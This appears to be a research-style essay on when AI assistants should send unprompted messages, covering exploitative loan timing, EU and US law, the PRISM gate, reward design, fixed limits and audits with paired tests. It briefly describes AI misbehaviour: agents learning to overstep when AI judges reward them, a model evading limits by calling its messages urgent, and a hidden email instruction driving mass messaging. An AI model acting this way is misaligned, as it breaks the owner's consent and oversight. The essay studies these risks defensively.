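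Perceived stress fell from 30.1 to 28.6 points over the 18 days, and symptoms of depression also declined. The study had no control group, so the app may not have been the cause. People who join a study when they are unusually stressed often feel better later anyway, and these participants also had four days of coaching. About 83 per cent said the timing was helpful or appropriate, but 57 per cent said they had ignored notifications.

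### A reminder and a loan

Suppose the owner in the bill example learns at 17:00 that their employer is cutting their hours. The assistant infers from the owner's messages that they are worried about money. The $400 bill is due tomorrow, and the late fee is $35. The owner has $150 in the bank and gets paid next week.

The assistant first sends a reminder, which mentions that the company grants one-week extensions on request. A minute later, it offers a two-week loan of 400 dollars for a charge of 60 dollars, an annual rate of about 390 per cent. The lender pays the assistant's maker 20 dollars for every loan accepted. Four questions might separate the two messages:

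| Question | Reminder | Loan |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interest does it serve? | The owner's, who can avoid a 35-dollar fee | The lender's and the maker's, since the owner pays 60 dollars to avoid 35 |
| Would the owner endorse the trigger if told? | Probably, since the trigger is the deadline | Probably not, since the trigger is fear about money |
| Would a delay change the answer? | Hardly, if the owner still has time to act | Often, once the owner has calmed down or asked for the extension |
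| Can the owner refuse? | Yes, with a tap | Yes, with a tap |

Asking about interests gives the right answer here, but only because the costs are known. If the company were about to cut off the electricity and charge 150 dollars to reconnect it, the same loan at the same moment would save the owner money. A lender may not know about the cutoff and has little reason to find out. Asking about interests also misses cases such as the assistant that deliberately sends reminders when its owner is anxious.

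The endorsement question covers those cases. A sender can test for endorsement by stating the trigger in the message. An assistant could easily write, "I'm telling you now because your meeting has ended," but a lender would hardly write, "We are offering this now because you seem frightened." Some people, though, would object to an assistant inferring their mood for any purpose, and a frightened person might approve a trigger that they would reject a week later. It is better to ask the owner about each use separately during setup, when they are calm.

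The effect of a delay is easier to measure. In an invented example, 30 of 100 worried owners accept the loan at 17:00, while only 12 of 100 similar owners accept the same offer at 09:00 the next day, before the bill is due. The choice of moment would then account for about 18 acceptances. But good timing also changes answers, as when someone ignores a reminder in a meeting but would have acted on it afterwards. So it matters which answer people still agree with later. If they tend to regret the loans they accepted at 17:00, the lender was exploiting their worry. Susser and colleagues would not accept a delay as a complete test, because they think a hidden influence can manipulate someone who would have made the same choice anyway.

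Being able to refuse is the weakest of the four tests, because the owner can dismiss either message with one tap. Stress may weaken a person's ability to refuse. The US Federal Trade Commission's standard for unfair practices, which Calo cites, is more demanding because it depends partly on whether consumers could reasonably have avoided the injury. A useful right to refuse would also let people stop later offers and undo a decision. EU law gives borrowers 14 days to withdraw from most consumer loans without giving a reason, so they can reconsider when they are calmer, though they must repay the money with interest for the days they had it.

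An offer clearly exploits the owner when the sender profits from an answer the owner would take back the next day. The loan fits this description even if no one planned the timing.

### Every seller picks a moment

Street vendors sell umbrellas when it rains, and supermarkets put sweets beside the till, so if choosing a moment were wrong, most selling would be wrong. Calo replies that digital companies can adapt to each person's weaknesses and do so for millions of people, whereas a salesperson can't read the moods of millions and mass advertising could not adapt to each person. He adds that the law should step in only where companies' interests diverge from their customers', because companies also have strong reasons to help and please them.

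The scale matters, but it does not explain what is wrong with the loan, which would be just as bad from a lender with one customer. A better reply is that rain creates a need for an umbrella, and the buyer will still be glad of it when they get home. Calo's florist also sells something the customer needs, but the higher price depends on her being upset. An agent may therefore choose a moment because the person needs something then, but not because they will agree to worse terms.

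The more serious objection is that a ban on stress signals would block help as well as exploitation. Sense2Stop could not work without these signals, and an ordinary assistant could use them to hold back unimportant messages after its owner has had bad news.

A ban on sensing stress would not stop sellers either, because they can use other data. In 2016, Keith Chen, then Uber's head of economic research, said that riders were more willing to pay higher prices when their phone batteries were low, but that Uber did not use this to set prices. The caregivers' app also used battery level, but to find a good moment for a mindfulness exercise.

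Restricting what an agent may do with a signal makes more sense. An agent that detects stress could send less, wait, or offer help that the person chose when calm. It would not be allowed to use the stress as a reason to make an offer if the sender profits when the person accepts. This rule depends on who gets paid, which an outsider can check more easily than what the sender intended. It would delay a cheap loan to someone who needed one that evening, but that person could still ask for the loan because the rule covers only unprompted offers.

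### What European law prohibits

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, in force since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It also bans systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts behaviour, or aims to, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Companies can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

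Having a bad afternoon does not count as a social or economic situation under Article 5. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the article explain that temporary circumstances such as over-indebtedness may count, while loneliness that anyone might experience generally does not. They give the example of a system that targets ads for predatory financial products at people in low-income areas who are in severe financial difficulty. The owner whose hours have been cut might therefore be protected because they are short of money, but not because they are upset.

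The ban on manipulative techniques covers more states of mind. It applies to a system's effect as well as its objective, and the guidelines recognise that a system can learn manipulative techniques without anyone intending it. It therefore covers the lender whose software discovers the moment by itself better than Susser and colleagues' account does. But both bans require significant harm. An owner who loses 25 dollars on one loan has probably not suffered significant harm, though someone who keeps taking out new loans to repay old ones may have. A companion app that keeps adults chatting for another minute is well below the threshold.

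The Act also bans systems that infer emotions from biometric data at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer's assistant may therefore not use heart rate to detect stress, even to postpone its messages. According to the guidelines, general monitoring of stress at work does not qualify for the exception, but inferring a mood from the content of a written message falls outside the ban because the content is not biometric data. An agent that reads team chats may therefore infer stress from what people write but not from how they type.

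Older consumer law fits the loan better. The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices treats a practice as aggressive if the trader knowingly exploits a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair a consumer's judgement. It does not require significant harm. But a lender could argue that it did not know about the reduced hours because only its software had that information. The Digital Services Act bars online platforms from showing minors advertisements based on profiling, so a platform could not lawfully target teenagers in the EU today in the way the 2017 document described.

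The Commission intends to fill some of the remaining gaps with a Digital Fairness Act. In its 2024 review of consumer law, it criticised addictive design, manipulative interfaces and personalised offers that exploit people's vulnerabilities. It consulted the public on the new law in 2025 and, in its work programme, scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so the Act does not yet bind anyone.

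### American laws on companion chatbots

Several American states have laws on companion chatbots. New York's took effect in November 2025 and defines a companion partly by whether it asks unprompted questions about emotions. It requires operators to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has similar requirements. For users the operator knows are minors, the chatbot must also suggest a break at least every three hours. An earlier version would have restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep using a chatbot, but legislators removed that provision. Neither law limits when a companion may message first or how it may respond to a goodbye. A chatbot could therefore tell a lonely adult that it exists only for them, as long as it discloses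 that it is an AI.

Washington State's House Bill 2225, from the 2026 session, lists manipulative techniques in a section that applies to chatbots used by minors. They include simulating distress, loneliness or guilt when the user wants to leave, and prompting the user to return for emotional support. The wording would cover "Please don't leave, I need you!" but probably not "Before you go, I want to say one more thing", the message that kept people in the experiment chatting longest.

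## How could an agent be trained to time its messages well?

Washington State's list of manipulative techniques covers manipulation around goodbyes, but no statute specifies when a reminder about a bill is welcome, so developers have to build that judgement into the agent. They need a written standard for good timing, examples of it, and a model trained on those examples.

### From written guidelines to a usable rule

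OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which it calls a formal framework for model behaviour. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) commits the company to optimising for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that does the user no good. A company that kept to this could not reward its assistant simply for being opened. The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) also advises limiting the damage from a model's mistakes by controlling side effects and staying within bounds. A needless message at night could count as a side effect, even if the agent did its task correctly.

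In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct meant to guide its models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) links the draft to growing concern in the industry about keeping future AI under human control. The code requires a model to fail at a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). An assistant that may not text its owner at night would then have to let a reminder wait rather than tag the owner in a shared document.

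Principles this broad settle cases where a company gains from a message the recipient regrets, but they don't help with the owner in a meeting, because sending the reminder and holding it back are both meant to benefit the owner. To train a model, a developer needs a rule that would usually lead two people to the same judgment about a message.

Bui and Evangelopoulos (2026), in *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy*, come closer to one. They work at Google Labs, and they propose four checks for anything a coding agent shows a developer unprompted:

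- The benefit exceeds the cost of interrupting now. If the same fact can safely wait, the agent stays silent.
- A reviewer can trace the message to the files, logs or conversations that support it.
- The form suits the situation, so the agent asks a question only when it lacks the developer's intent and drafts the work only when there is little doubt about what to do.
- The developer's reaction changes what the agent does next time.

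A labeller could apply most of these checks to a record of a single moment, but the last one requires a series of messages to the same person.

### What each label gets wrong

A label is a recorded judgement that a model learns from. Each example for timing describes what was on the screen or in the inbox at a given moment, and its label records whether a message was welcome then.

| Label | What it misses |
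|---|---|
| The person accepted or dismissed a message | Whether they were reacting to the timing or the content, and what would have happened if the agent had stayed silent |
| The recipient marked a window of acceptable moments, as in PITCH | What they would have wanted before they knew how things turned out |
| The person asked an AI for help at that moment, as in ProAgentBench | Needs they had not noticed |
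| Another AI model judged the moment | How the interruption felt |

People can dismiss a message at 14:00 and welcome the same message at 18:00. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, Oh, Do and colleagues (2026) presented 30 people with scenarios in which an agent offered unrequested help. Participants often rejected help that competed with what they were doing, but accepted it when the agent did the work while they slept, even if they had to correct the result. A model trained only on the rejections would learn that people do not want this kind of help. An app could offer separate buttons for "not now" and "not useful", but people would have to think about which to press.

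Accepted offers can mislead a model more seriously. The worried owner took the loan at 17:00, so a model trained on that response would learn that bad news is a good time to offer credit. A developer could instead ask the owner to label the offer the next day, when they are calmer, and leave every offer that earns the assistant's maker a commission out of the training data. People may also misjudge messages about things they had never considered. The position paper *Knowing Isn't Understanding* points out that users sometimes don't know what is missing or risky, so an agent that extrapolates from their past behaviour can't help them with it.

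An agent can record reactions only to the messages it sends. Suppose it writes often at lunchtime, but at night only when it is nearly certain the message will be welcome. Its few night messages will have a high acceptance rate, so a model trained on them could overrate nights. The standard correction weights each recorded reaction by 1 divided by the probability that the agent would have sent the message. A night message with a 5 per cent chance of being sent counts 20 times, and a lunchtime message with an 80 per cent chance counts 1.25 times. This correction fails for moments when the agent never writes, because there are no reactions to weight. The agent therefore has to send some messages at random, as apps do in micro-randomised trials.

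AI judges are cheap and can label any moment, including those when the agent stays silent. But Oh and colleagues found that AI judgements of whether a user would trust an agent mostly tracked the quality of its work, and hardly changed when the agent did more on its own than the user had allowed. Human participants lost trust sharply after one such overstep, even when the outcome was correct, and later good behaviour did not necessarily restore it.

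### Training the gate

*PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate, also called PRISM, that estimates at each moment the probability that the person needs help and the probability that they would accept an offer of it.

Fu and colleagues first had a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, work through recorded activity and give its own proposals and probabilities. They then kept the examples that scored highest on the following measure:

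1 if the person accepts − (error in need)² − (error in acceptance)²

Suppose the strong model puts need at 0.9 and acceptance at 0.8. If the help is needed and accepted, the example scores 1 − 0.01 − 0.04 = 0.95. If it is neither, the example scores 0 − 0.81 − 0.64 = −1.45 and is discarded. Filtering left 1,800 examples, less than a third of the original data. Fu and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on them in about two and a half hours on one graphics processor. About 23 per cent of the model's proposals were unwelcome when it was trained on the filtered data, compared with 27.6 per cent when it was trained on the unfiltered data.

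The model's probabilities also have to be calibrated, which means people should accept about 70 of every 100 offers it rates at 70 per cent. Fu and colleagues rescaled the probabilities after training, using one adjustable number for need and another for acceptance. The average gap between predicted and actual rates fell from 21.5 to 12.2 percentage points for need and from 13.2 to 7.4 for acceptance, so the estimates were still rough.

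### Setting the threshold

PRISM sends a message if the estimated probability of acceptance reaches a threshold:

cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + probability of need × cost of missed help)

The formula comes from comparing the expected loss from writing with the expected loss from staying silent. Let *a* be the probability of acceptance, *n* the probability of need, *F* the loss from a false alarm and *M* the loss from missed help. If the agent writes, it loses *F* whenever the person rejects the message, so its expected loss is (1 − *a*) × *F*. If it stays silent, it loses *M* only when the person needed the help and would have accepted it, so its expected loss is *a* × *n* × *M*. Writing is at least as good as staying silent when the first loss is no larger than the second, and rearranging that inequality gives the threshold.

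For the bill, an interruption during the meeting costs 12 dollars. The probability that the owner needs the reminder is 0.3 and the late fee is 35 dollars, so an accepted reminder saves 10.50 dollars on average. The threshold for the chance of acceptance is 12 ÷ (12 + 10.50), or 0.53. After the meeting, an interruption costs 2 dollars and the threshold falls to 2 ÷ (2 + 10.50), or 0.16. An agent that puts the chance of acceptance at 0.4 would stay silent during the meeting and write afterwards.

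If the person has a 0.6 chance of accepting the reminder, PRISM would have the agent send it during the meeting, because the expected loss is 0.4 × 12 = 4.80 dollars from writing and 0.6 × 10.50 = 6.30 dollars from silence. The basic rule for interruptions would have the agent wait, because the reminder is worth 10.50 dollars and the interruption costs 12. The rules disagree because PRISM counts the cost of an interruption only when the person rejects the message, although reading a reminder they accept also interrupts their listening.

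PRISM also compares sending a message now with never sending it, so it doesn't account for the chance that an hour later would be a better time. Its penalties for missed help and false alarms are fixed, although Fu and colleagues acknowledge that missed help does more harm near a deadline and a false alarm does less when someone is visibly stuck.

### What PRISM's results show

Fu and colleagues tested PRISM on 233 recorded moments from ProactiveBench, a public benchmark that covers coding, writing and daily life. Three language models voted on whether each proposal was needed and likely to be accepted. Their verdict matched the majority view of seven volunteers in 89 per cent of a sample of 229 moments.

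| Model | Share of wanted help it offered | Share of its proposals that were unwelcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 54.6% |
| GPT-4o | 98.1% | 51.9% |
| Qwen2-7B, trained earlier for this benchmark | 100% | 50.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.1% | 27.6% |
| PRISM | 98.9% | 22.9% |

Human experts also preferred PRISM to DeepSeek-R1, judging 25.9 per cent of PRISM's proposals unwelcome, compared with 29.7 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's. The commercial models in the table are old, so its results are weak evidence about current ones.

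It also provides little evidence about when to stay silent. The published percentages imply that PRISM made a proposal at 231 of the 233 moments, and that both of its silences were mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 stayed silent 16 times, 13 of them correctly. PRISM beat its teacher because the judges preferred its proposals. An assistant that checks an inbox every half hour needs to be good at holding back.

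Fu and colleagues compared signals that PRISM could use to decide when to make a proposal. When it relied on acceptance alone, 62.5 per cent of its proposals were unwelcome, which they attribute to people often accepting suggestions that are helpful but badly timed. The figure was 29.1 per cent with need alone and 25.2 per cent with both, falling to 22.9 per cent after calibration. A company that trains an agent on clicks is using roughly the acceptance-only method, which performed worst.

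The cost formula can make an agent's decisions worse if the probabilities are wrong. Fu and colleagues compared PRISM's threshold with a fixed threshold of 0.5 on the untrained Qwen3-8B, whose estimates of need were unreliable. The fixed threshold caught 92.4 per cent of the cases where help was wanted, and 28.2 per cent of its proposals were unwelcome. PRISM's threshold caught 72.4 per cent, and 31.7 per cent of its proposals were unwelcome. A developer who has not checked that the model's probabilities are calibrated should therefore start with a fixed threshold.

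A developer can adjust how readily an agent offers help without retraining it, by changing how much a false alarm counts relative to a missed opportunity. When a false alarm counted a quarter as much as a missed opportunity, PRISM missed no wanted help, but 29.6 per cent of its proposals were unwelcome. When a false alarm counted 1.2 times as much, that share fell to 23.2 per cent, but PRISM missed about a tenth of the wanted help.

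PRISM also has the model reason about a case once more before deciding, but only if the estimated acceptance lies within 0.1 of the threshold. For the bill during the meeting, that would be any estimate between 0.43 and 0.63. The extra step ran in about 11 per cent of cases and raised the F1 score from 83.1 to 88.2, while the slowest responses took 196 milliseconds instead of 176. Reasoning about every case took 312 milliseconds and gave a lower F1 score of 86.8.

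### Adapting to one person

A gate trained on many people starts with no data about a particular owner. One simple method treats the general estimate as if it came from a set number of past messages to the owner, then adds the real ones as they come in. Suppose the general model predicts that the owner will accept 60 per cent of evening messages, and the developer gives that estimate the weight of ten messages. The owner then accepts two of the first eight. The new estimate is (6 + 2) ÷ (10 + 8), or about 0.44. With a threshold of 0.53, the agent would have sent an evening message before those eight, but now it stays silent.

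Like a bandit algorithm, though, the agent still has to try an evening message occasionally, or it would not notice if the owner changed jobs and became free then. Given Oh and colleagues' finding about trust, such experiments are risky when the agent acts for the owner, but an occasional late reminder is a minor mistake.

Bui and Evangelopoulos list reactions that could inform these updates, including accepting, dismissing or putting off a message, editing a draft, and later giving the agent similar work. They cite a two-month test in which Al Awad and colleagues (2025) used developers' feedback to adjust how long a tool waited before showing a code suggestion. The acceptance rate rose from 4.9 to 18.6 per cent, and the tool wasted 75 per cent fewer calls to the language model. However, a tool can raise its acceptance rate just by showing fewer suggestions, so developers may not have accepted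 more of them in total.

Few products seem to learn in this way. Bui and Evangelopoulos examined public documentation for five coding agents, including GitHub Copilot and Claude Code Routines. None of it described calculating how disruptive an interruption would be or treating staying silent as an option. Only Cursor Automations had anything like learning from an individual developer. It had a memory feature, but the feature's effect on what the agent shows was unclear. The companies may do more than they document.

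### Actions other than send and stay silent

A gate that can only send a message or stay silent can't learn to do useful work quietly. Bui and Evangelopoulos let their agent notify, question, draft or stay silent, and it picks the option with the greatest expected benefit after subtracting the disruption from interrupting. In the bill example, the agent could notify the owner that payment is due tomorrow, ask whether to request an extension, or draft the request and leave it for the owner to find. During the meeting, drafting delivers most of the benefit with almost no disruption.

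Google Labs' *The future of agentic coding is focus* also describes silence as an explicit decision. If the agent records "considered this and stayed silent", a developer can later label that choice for training, which isn't possible when the agent simply produces no output. Bui and Evangelopoulos present no measurements of their design, so its advantage over a plain gate is still a prediction.

Yang (2026), in *Proactive AI*, adds an action that the four lack. The agent can schedule a time to reconsider without deciding what it will write. In Yang's example, a user mentions an interview the next day. A system that prepares "Good luck with your interview today!" in advance will send it even if the user has since said the interview was cancelled. In Yang's design, any new message from the user can change or cancel the plan, and the agent checks every planned message against the latest information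 before sending it.

### Rewarding a sequence of decisions

Once waiting is an action, the agent has to learn that it can pay off later, which a label for a single moment does not teach. Reinforcement learning can, if someone supplies a reward. Xie, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PASK*, state one for assistants that follow a person's activity continuously:

help given − λ × interruption cost, summed over time with later steps counting for less

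The developer picks λ, which sets how much interruptions matter, so the same training method can produce an agent that waits or one that interrupts. If an hour's delay reduces the reward in the bill example by 10 per cent, then at λ = 1 writing in the meeting earns 10.50 − 12 = −1.50 and waiting an hour earns 0.9 × (10.50 − 2) = 7.65, so the agent learns to wait. At λ = 0.05, writing at once earns 9.90 and waiting earns 9.36, so it learns to interrupt the meeting.

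In PASK, the model chooses at each step between silence, a quick answer, and fuller help that draws on its memory of the person. It can still stay silent after looking up that memory. Xie and colleagues first trained it on about 100,000 examples, some synthetic, and then used reinforcement learning to better match what people wanted. On their own benchmark, many models were good at either helping or staying silent but not both, and targeted training improved this substantially.

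An agent that learned by trial and error on real owners would send them many bad messages, so it would be better to practise in a simulation. Oh and colleagues built a simulation called Proactivity-Gym, though they use it for testing, not training. It has ten scenarios of seven to ten simulated days each, with a clock, working tools and three kinds of simulated user who differ in how much they let the agent do alone. Across 23 combinations of models and agent software, the quality of an agent's work was only weakly related to how well it scheduled that work (a correlation of 0.31). The agents had particular trouble postponing work that competed with the user's own work.

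The simulation would need a better judge before it could be used to train agents. If AI judges barely notice when an agent oversteps, an agent rewarded by them will learn to overstep while doing good work. Rewarding only useful work has a similar flaw. Useful work is only weakly correlated with knowing when to wait, so an agent could improve at the first without learning the second.

### An's objection

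One paper argues that the main obstacle is the lack of a trustworthy reward. Health apps can learn timing by randomising when they send messages, because they have a validated short-term outcome, such as steps in the next half hour. A general-purpose assistant has no equivalent, because a paid bill, a better paragraph and a calmer evening have no common measure. A developer who trains it on a single score is therefore using a measure nobody has validated.

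One option is to judge each kind of message by its own outcome instead of using a single score for all of them. For a bill reminder, the outcome is whether the owner paid on time. An assistant could choose at random between moments that seem about equally good and compare the results. A thousand owners who each get three such reminders a week would provide about 156,000 randomly timed reminders a year. This works for recurring tasks with a clear endpoint, but it doesn't cover rare warnings or suggestions, such as an idea for improving a paragraph.

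It also measures only the benefit. To learn how much its messages bother people, the agent has to ask them. It could ask about one message in twenty, the day after sending it, whether the owner was glad to get it when it came. An owner who gets three messages a week would then answer about eight questions a year. That is too few to learn one person's habits but enough, across many owners, to tell whether a gate is improving. Only people who still use the assistant would answer, so the people it annoyed most would be missing.

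Google's *Measuring what matters with Jules* notes that public benchmarks test well-defined tasks and that none exists for open-ended goals. It proposes grading agents on what they decide matters, on their evidence and on whether they interrupt. Bui and Evangelopoulos sketch separate scores for the decision, its grounding in evidence and the agent's improvement after feedback. Grounding is fairly easy to check, but someone still has to judge whether the agent should have interrupted, so An's objection applies there too.

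An's proposed benchmark explicitly penalizes interruptions. He ran its automated scoring on 131.5 hours of recordings with artificially seeded labels, and it could distinguish between his reference policies. This shows that the scoring is sensitive to differences between agents, but not that people would prefer the higher-scoring ones.

The objection also overstates how well health apps work. After a bad week, the medical interns' moods rose slightly in weeks when they got messages, but the messages had no effect on their long-term mental health. A health app's short-term outcome is useful because researchers agreed on it in advance, and makers of assistants could do the same for one task at a time. Until they do, a reward for good timing in general will mostly reflect the preferences of whoever wrote it, and developers have good reason to keep some norms out of training altogether.

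### What to leave outside the model

A fixed limit is ordinary code that checks a message before it is sent. Yang has the model judge content, relevance and tone, and leaves clocks, the order of events and permission to deliver to ordinary software, which applies the user's quiet hours and limits on the number of messages.

Fixed limits are most useful where the model is least reliable. A faulty model that finds something to report at every check would send 48 messages a day on OpenClaw's default timer, but a contact budget of four a day would stop it after the fourth. An email containing hidden instructions might persuade a model to write to everyone in the address book, but a list of permitted recipients would still block messages to anyone not on it. The owner can also read and change a fixed limit, whereas nobody can read the rule a trained model has learned about sending messages in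 the evening.

Fixed limits handle exceptions poorly. Quiet hours from 22:00 to 08:00 suit most people but would silence an assistant while a night nurse is awake. An assistant can also use up its daily message budget on trivial messages before lunch and have none left to report a cancelled flight. Learned judgement handles such cases better, so the two have to work together, with the model deciding when to send messages within limits it cannot change.

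| Norm | Where it belongs | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Who may hear from the agent | A list outside the model | Consent is a fact about a person, and a model can't deduce it from their number being in the address book |
| Quiet hours | Outside, set by the owner | Software knows the time reliably, and a mistake wakes somebody |
| Contact budget | Outside, counting tags and comments too | The total builds up over separate runs that the model may not remember |
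| Alerts that must always go out | Outside, listed by type of event | A gate could suppress a security warning it thinks unwelcome |
| No paid offers prompted by stress | Outside, by keeping the signal from whatever makes offers | The reward may favour the offer |
| Price of an interruption | A setting that the gate reads | People differ, and the owner can change it without retraining |
| Whether to write now, wait or draft | The trained gate | The answer depends on the deadline, the calendar and what else has arrived |
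| Wording, and the choice among permitted channels | The model | Both depend on the content |

Emergencies are the hardest case to write a rule for. If the model decides what counts as urgent, it can get around any limit by calling its message urgent. Listing urgent events in advance, such as a fraud alert or a flight cancelled within 12 hours, prevents this but leaves out emergencies that nobody foresaw. A reasonable compromise would let the model break quiet hours for an unlisted event once a month, then ask the owner whether it was right to do so. A list of recipients can also fall short. People on the consent list for Google's Team Agent did not remember agreeing to private messages.

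Yang also includes an optional limit on silence. After a set period without contact, the system must message the user at the next opportunity the other rules allow, even if the model would not have chosen to. This has some value for a monitoring agent, because a weekly "nothing to report" tells the user that the program hasn't crashed. But a companion app with the same rule would have to write to a user who had stopped wanting to talk, so the rule should be off unless the user turns it on.

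The limits also need to return delayed messages to the model. If quiet hours hold a bill reminder until 08:00, the owner may have paid the bill at midnight, so the agent should decide again in the morning instead of sending the old text. Each blocked attempt also provides a training label without disturbing anyone. If a model tries to text its owner at 02:00, the developer should keep the record so that the next version can learn from the mistake.

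## How could an outside auditor check an agent's timing?

A developer that keeps a record of blocked messages can correct its own agent, but a regulator or consumer group needs another way to check how the agent times its messages. Reading the messages is not enough, because a loan offer that arrives an hour after bad news can have the same words, price and conditions as one that arrives on a quiet morning. An auditor can detect the problem only by comparing many messages with the recipients' circumstances when the agent sent them.

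Researchers on housing discrimination in the United States have long faced the same difficulty, so they send two trained testers with equivalent incomes and backgrounds, for example one white and one black, to ask about the same flat. *Paired Testing and the Housing Discrimination Studies* (2014), published by the US housing department, describes a 2012 study with 8,047 such tests. Landlords and letting agents almost always told renters who came in person about at least one available flat, so the notes from a single visit would usually have looked normal. But across the tests, white testers were 9 percentage points more likely than black testers to be told about more flats than their partner.

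### What a contact log has to hold

A contact log records every contact decision an agent makes, including decisions to stay silent. The operator, the company that runs the agent, would normally keep it. The table shows an entry for the loan offer that followed the cut in the owner's working hours.

| What the log records | Example | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Local time, and what started the check | 17:01, new email | To see which events the offers follow |
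| Signals available to the agent | Email about reduced hours, balance of 150 dollars, bill due tomorrow | To see what could have influenced the decision |
| Options considered, with their scores | Offer now 0.30, offer at 09:00 0.12, mention the extension, stay silent | To see whether the agent preferred the worse moment for the owner |
| Decision, and any limit that blocked it | Offer now | To count the silences as well as the messages |
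| Recipient, channel and text | Owner, push notification, the offer | To see whom the agent interrupted, and how |
| Who profits | The lender pays the maker 20 dollars per loan | To separate sales from help |
| Response | Accepted at once, regretted the next day | To see whether the person stood by the answer |
| Versions and settings | Model, prompt, threshold, quiet hours | To run the same decision again |

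Some companies already divide the decision into steps that could be logged. According to Meta, Facebook's system generates possible notifications, removes any that the user's settings rule out, and scores the rest. It then decides whether to show each one inside Facebook and, separately, whether to push it to the phone. Meta describes the system only in general, but an auditor would need the result of each step for each notification.

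Recording the signals is harder when a language model makes the decision, because the model may have read a whole inbox. Its explanation of the decision is also unreliable. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models can give plausible reasons for an answer without mentioning the feature of the prompt that changed it. The log should keep everything the model read, so that an auditor can change one fact and run the decision again.

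### Analysing the log

With a complete log, including the times an agent sent nothing, an auditor can compare how often it sends a message in different circumstances. Suppose an agent considers sending a loan offer 20,000 times in a month. On 2,000 of those occasions it has information about bad news, and it sends 200 offers, or 10 per cent. On the other 18,000 it sends 360, or 2 per cent. Someone who saw only the 560 offers might think that bad news mattered little, because most of them did not follow it.

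The comparison does not prove that bad news caused the offers. People who have just had bad news about money may also have more unpaid bills, and the agent may be responding to those instead. An auditor can compare moments with the same balance and deadline, but people may still differ in ways the log does not record. Twitter's engineers had the same problem with their records of opened and ignored notifications.

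Regulators have already used company data in a similar way. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) draws on TikTok's internal data and documents, among other evidence. The Commission criticises the company for disregarding how long minors use the app at night and how often users open it. Such an analysis depends on what the operator chose to record. If the operator deletes the records of when the agent stayed silent, nobody can calculate the 10 and 2 per cent.

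### A paired test, worked through

In a paired test, the auditor gives the agent two situations that differ in one fact, to see whether that fact affects its timing. For example, the agent might see the same bill, balance and deadline twice, but in one version the owner has also told a friend in a message that they are frightened about money. The auditor needs a working copy of the agent, or enough access to run it on invented situations, but no data about real people.

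In an invented test with 200 pairs, the agent sends the loan offer to the stressed owner in 46 and to the calm owner in 30:

| | Offer to the calm owner | No offer to the calm owner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer to the stressed owner | 22 | 24 | 46 |
| No offer to the stressed owner | 8 | 146 | 154 |
| Total | 30 | 170 | 200 |

In 168 pairs the agent did the same thing both times, so these pairs contain no evidence about the direction of any effect. The other 32 split 24 to 8. If stress made no difference, each of the 32 would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, measures how far the split is from even:

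(24 − 8)² ÷ (24 + 8) = 256 ÷ 32 = 8.0

A value of 8.0 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.005, so chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about five times in 1,000 (seven by an exact calculation). The stress signal raised the rate of offers by 8 percentage points, from 15 to 23 per cent, with a margin of error of about 5 points.

Housing researchers report two figures for such results. The National Academies' *Measuring Housing Discrimination in a National Study* calls the share of pairs that went one way the gross measure, which is 12 per cent here. The net measure subtracts the share that went the other way, leaving 8 per cent. The 2012 study emphasised the net measure because the gross measure includes a lot of random variation. Language models also vary from run to run, so the net figure is the better estimate here too. The net figure can be too low, though, if the agent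 has some other reason to target calm people in the remaining pairs, because the two effects cancel out.

The test works poorly for rare behaviour. If the agent makes loan offers so seldom that only four pairs differ, the p-value is 0.125 even when all four differ in the same direction. The test also requires the pairs to be independent. An auditor who runs ten stories 20 times each has 200 pairs but little more than ten separate situations.

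*The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (Shin, Han et al., 2026) used a similar design to test advice. Six commercial models received the same facts about rash plans, such as quitting a job and borrowing to expand an online shop after one profitable month. In one version, the user also expressed burnout, loneliness and desperation. The models' average support for the plans, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 18.6 without these emotions and 31.5 with them. Gemini 3.1 Pro's support rose by 22.6 points, while Claude Opus 4.8's did not change significantly.

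People who describe their feelings usually write more, so Shin and colleagues kept the number of messages the same in both versions. Cut-off and empty replies in their first round of data made two of the strongest models look unaffected by emotion, but when they collected those replies again, both models were affected. The study measured how models answer a distressed person, so it is weaker evidence about whether an agent would write to that person unprompted.

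### When stress should change the decision

The same calculation can condemn a good agent. Suppose the auditor repeats the test with a message telling the owner that the company grants one-week extensions, and then with a parcel update that can wait:

| Message | Sent to stressed owner | Sent to calm owner | Stressed only | Calm only | McNemar's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan offer that pays the maker | 46 | 30 | 24 | 8 | 8.0 |
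| Note about the extension | 70 | 54 | 24 | 8 | 8.0 |
| Parcel update | 60 | 80 | 6 | 26 | 12.5 |

The loan offer and the note about the extension give identical test results, although most owners would welcome the note. The parcel update gives the largest value because the agent leaves worried people alone. McNemar's test detects whether stress changes the agent's decision, but the auditor has to judge separately whether the change is proper. Here only the loan offer is improper, because the agent's maker profits from it.

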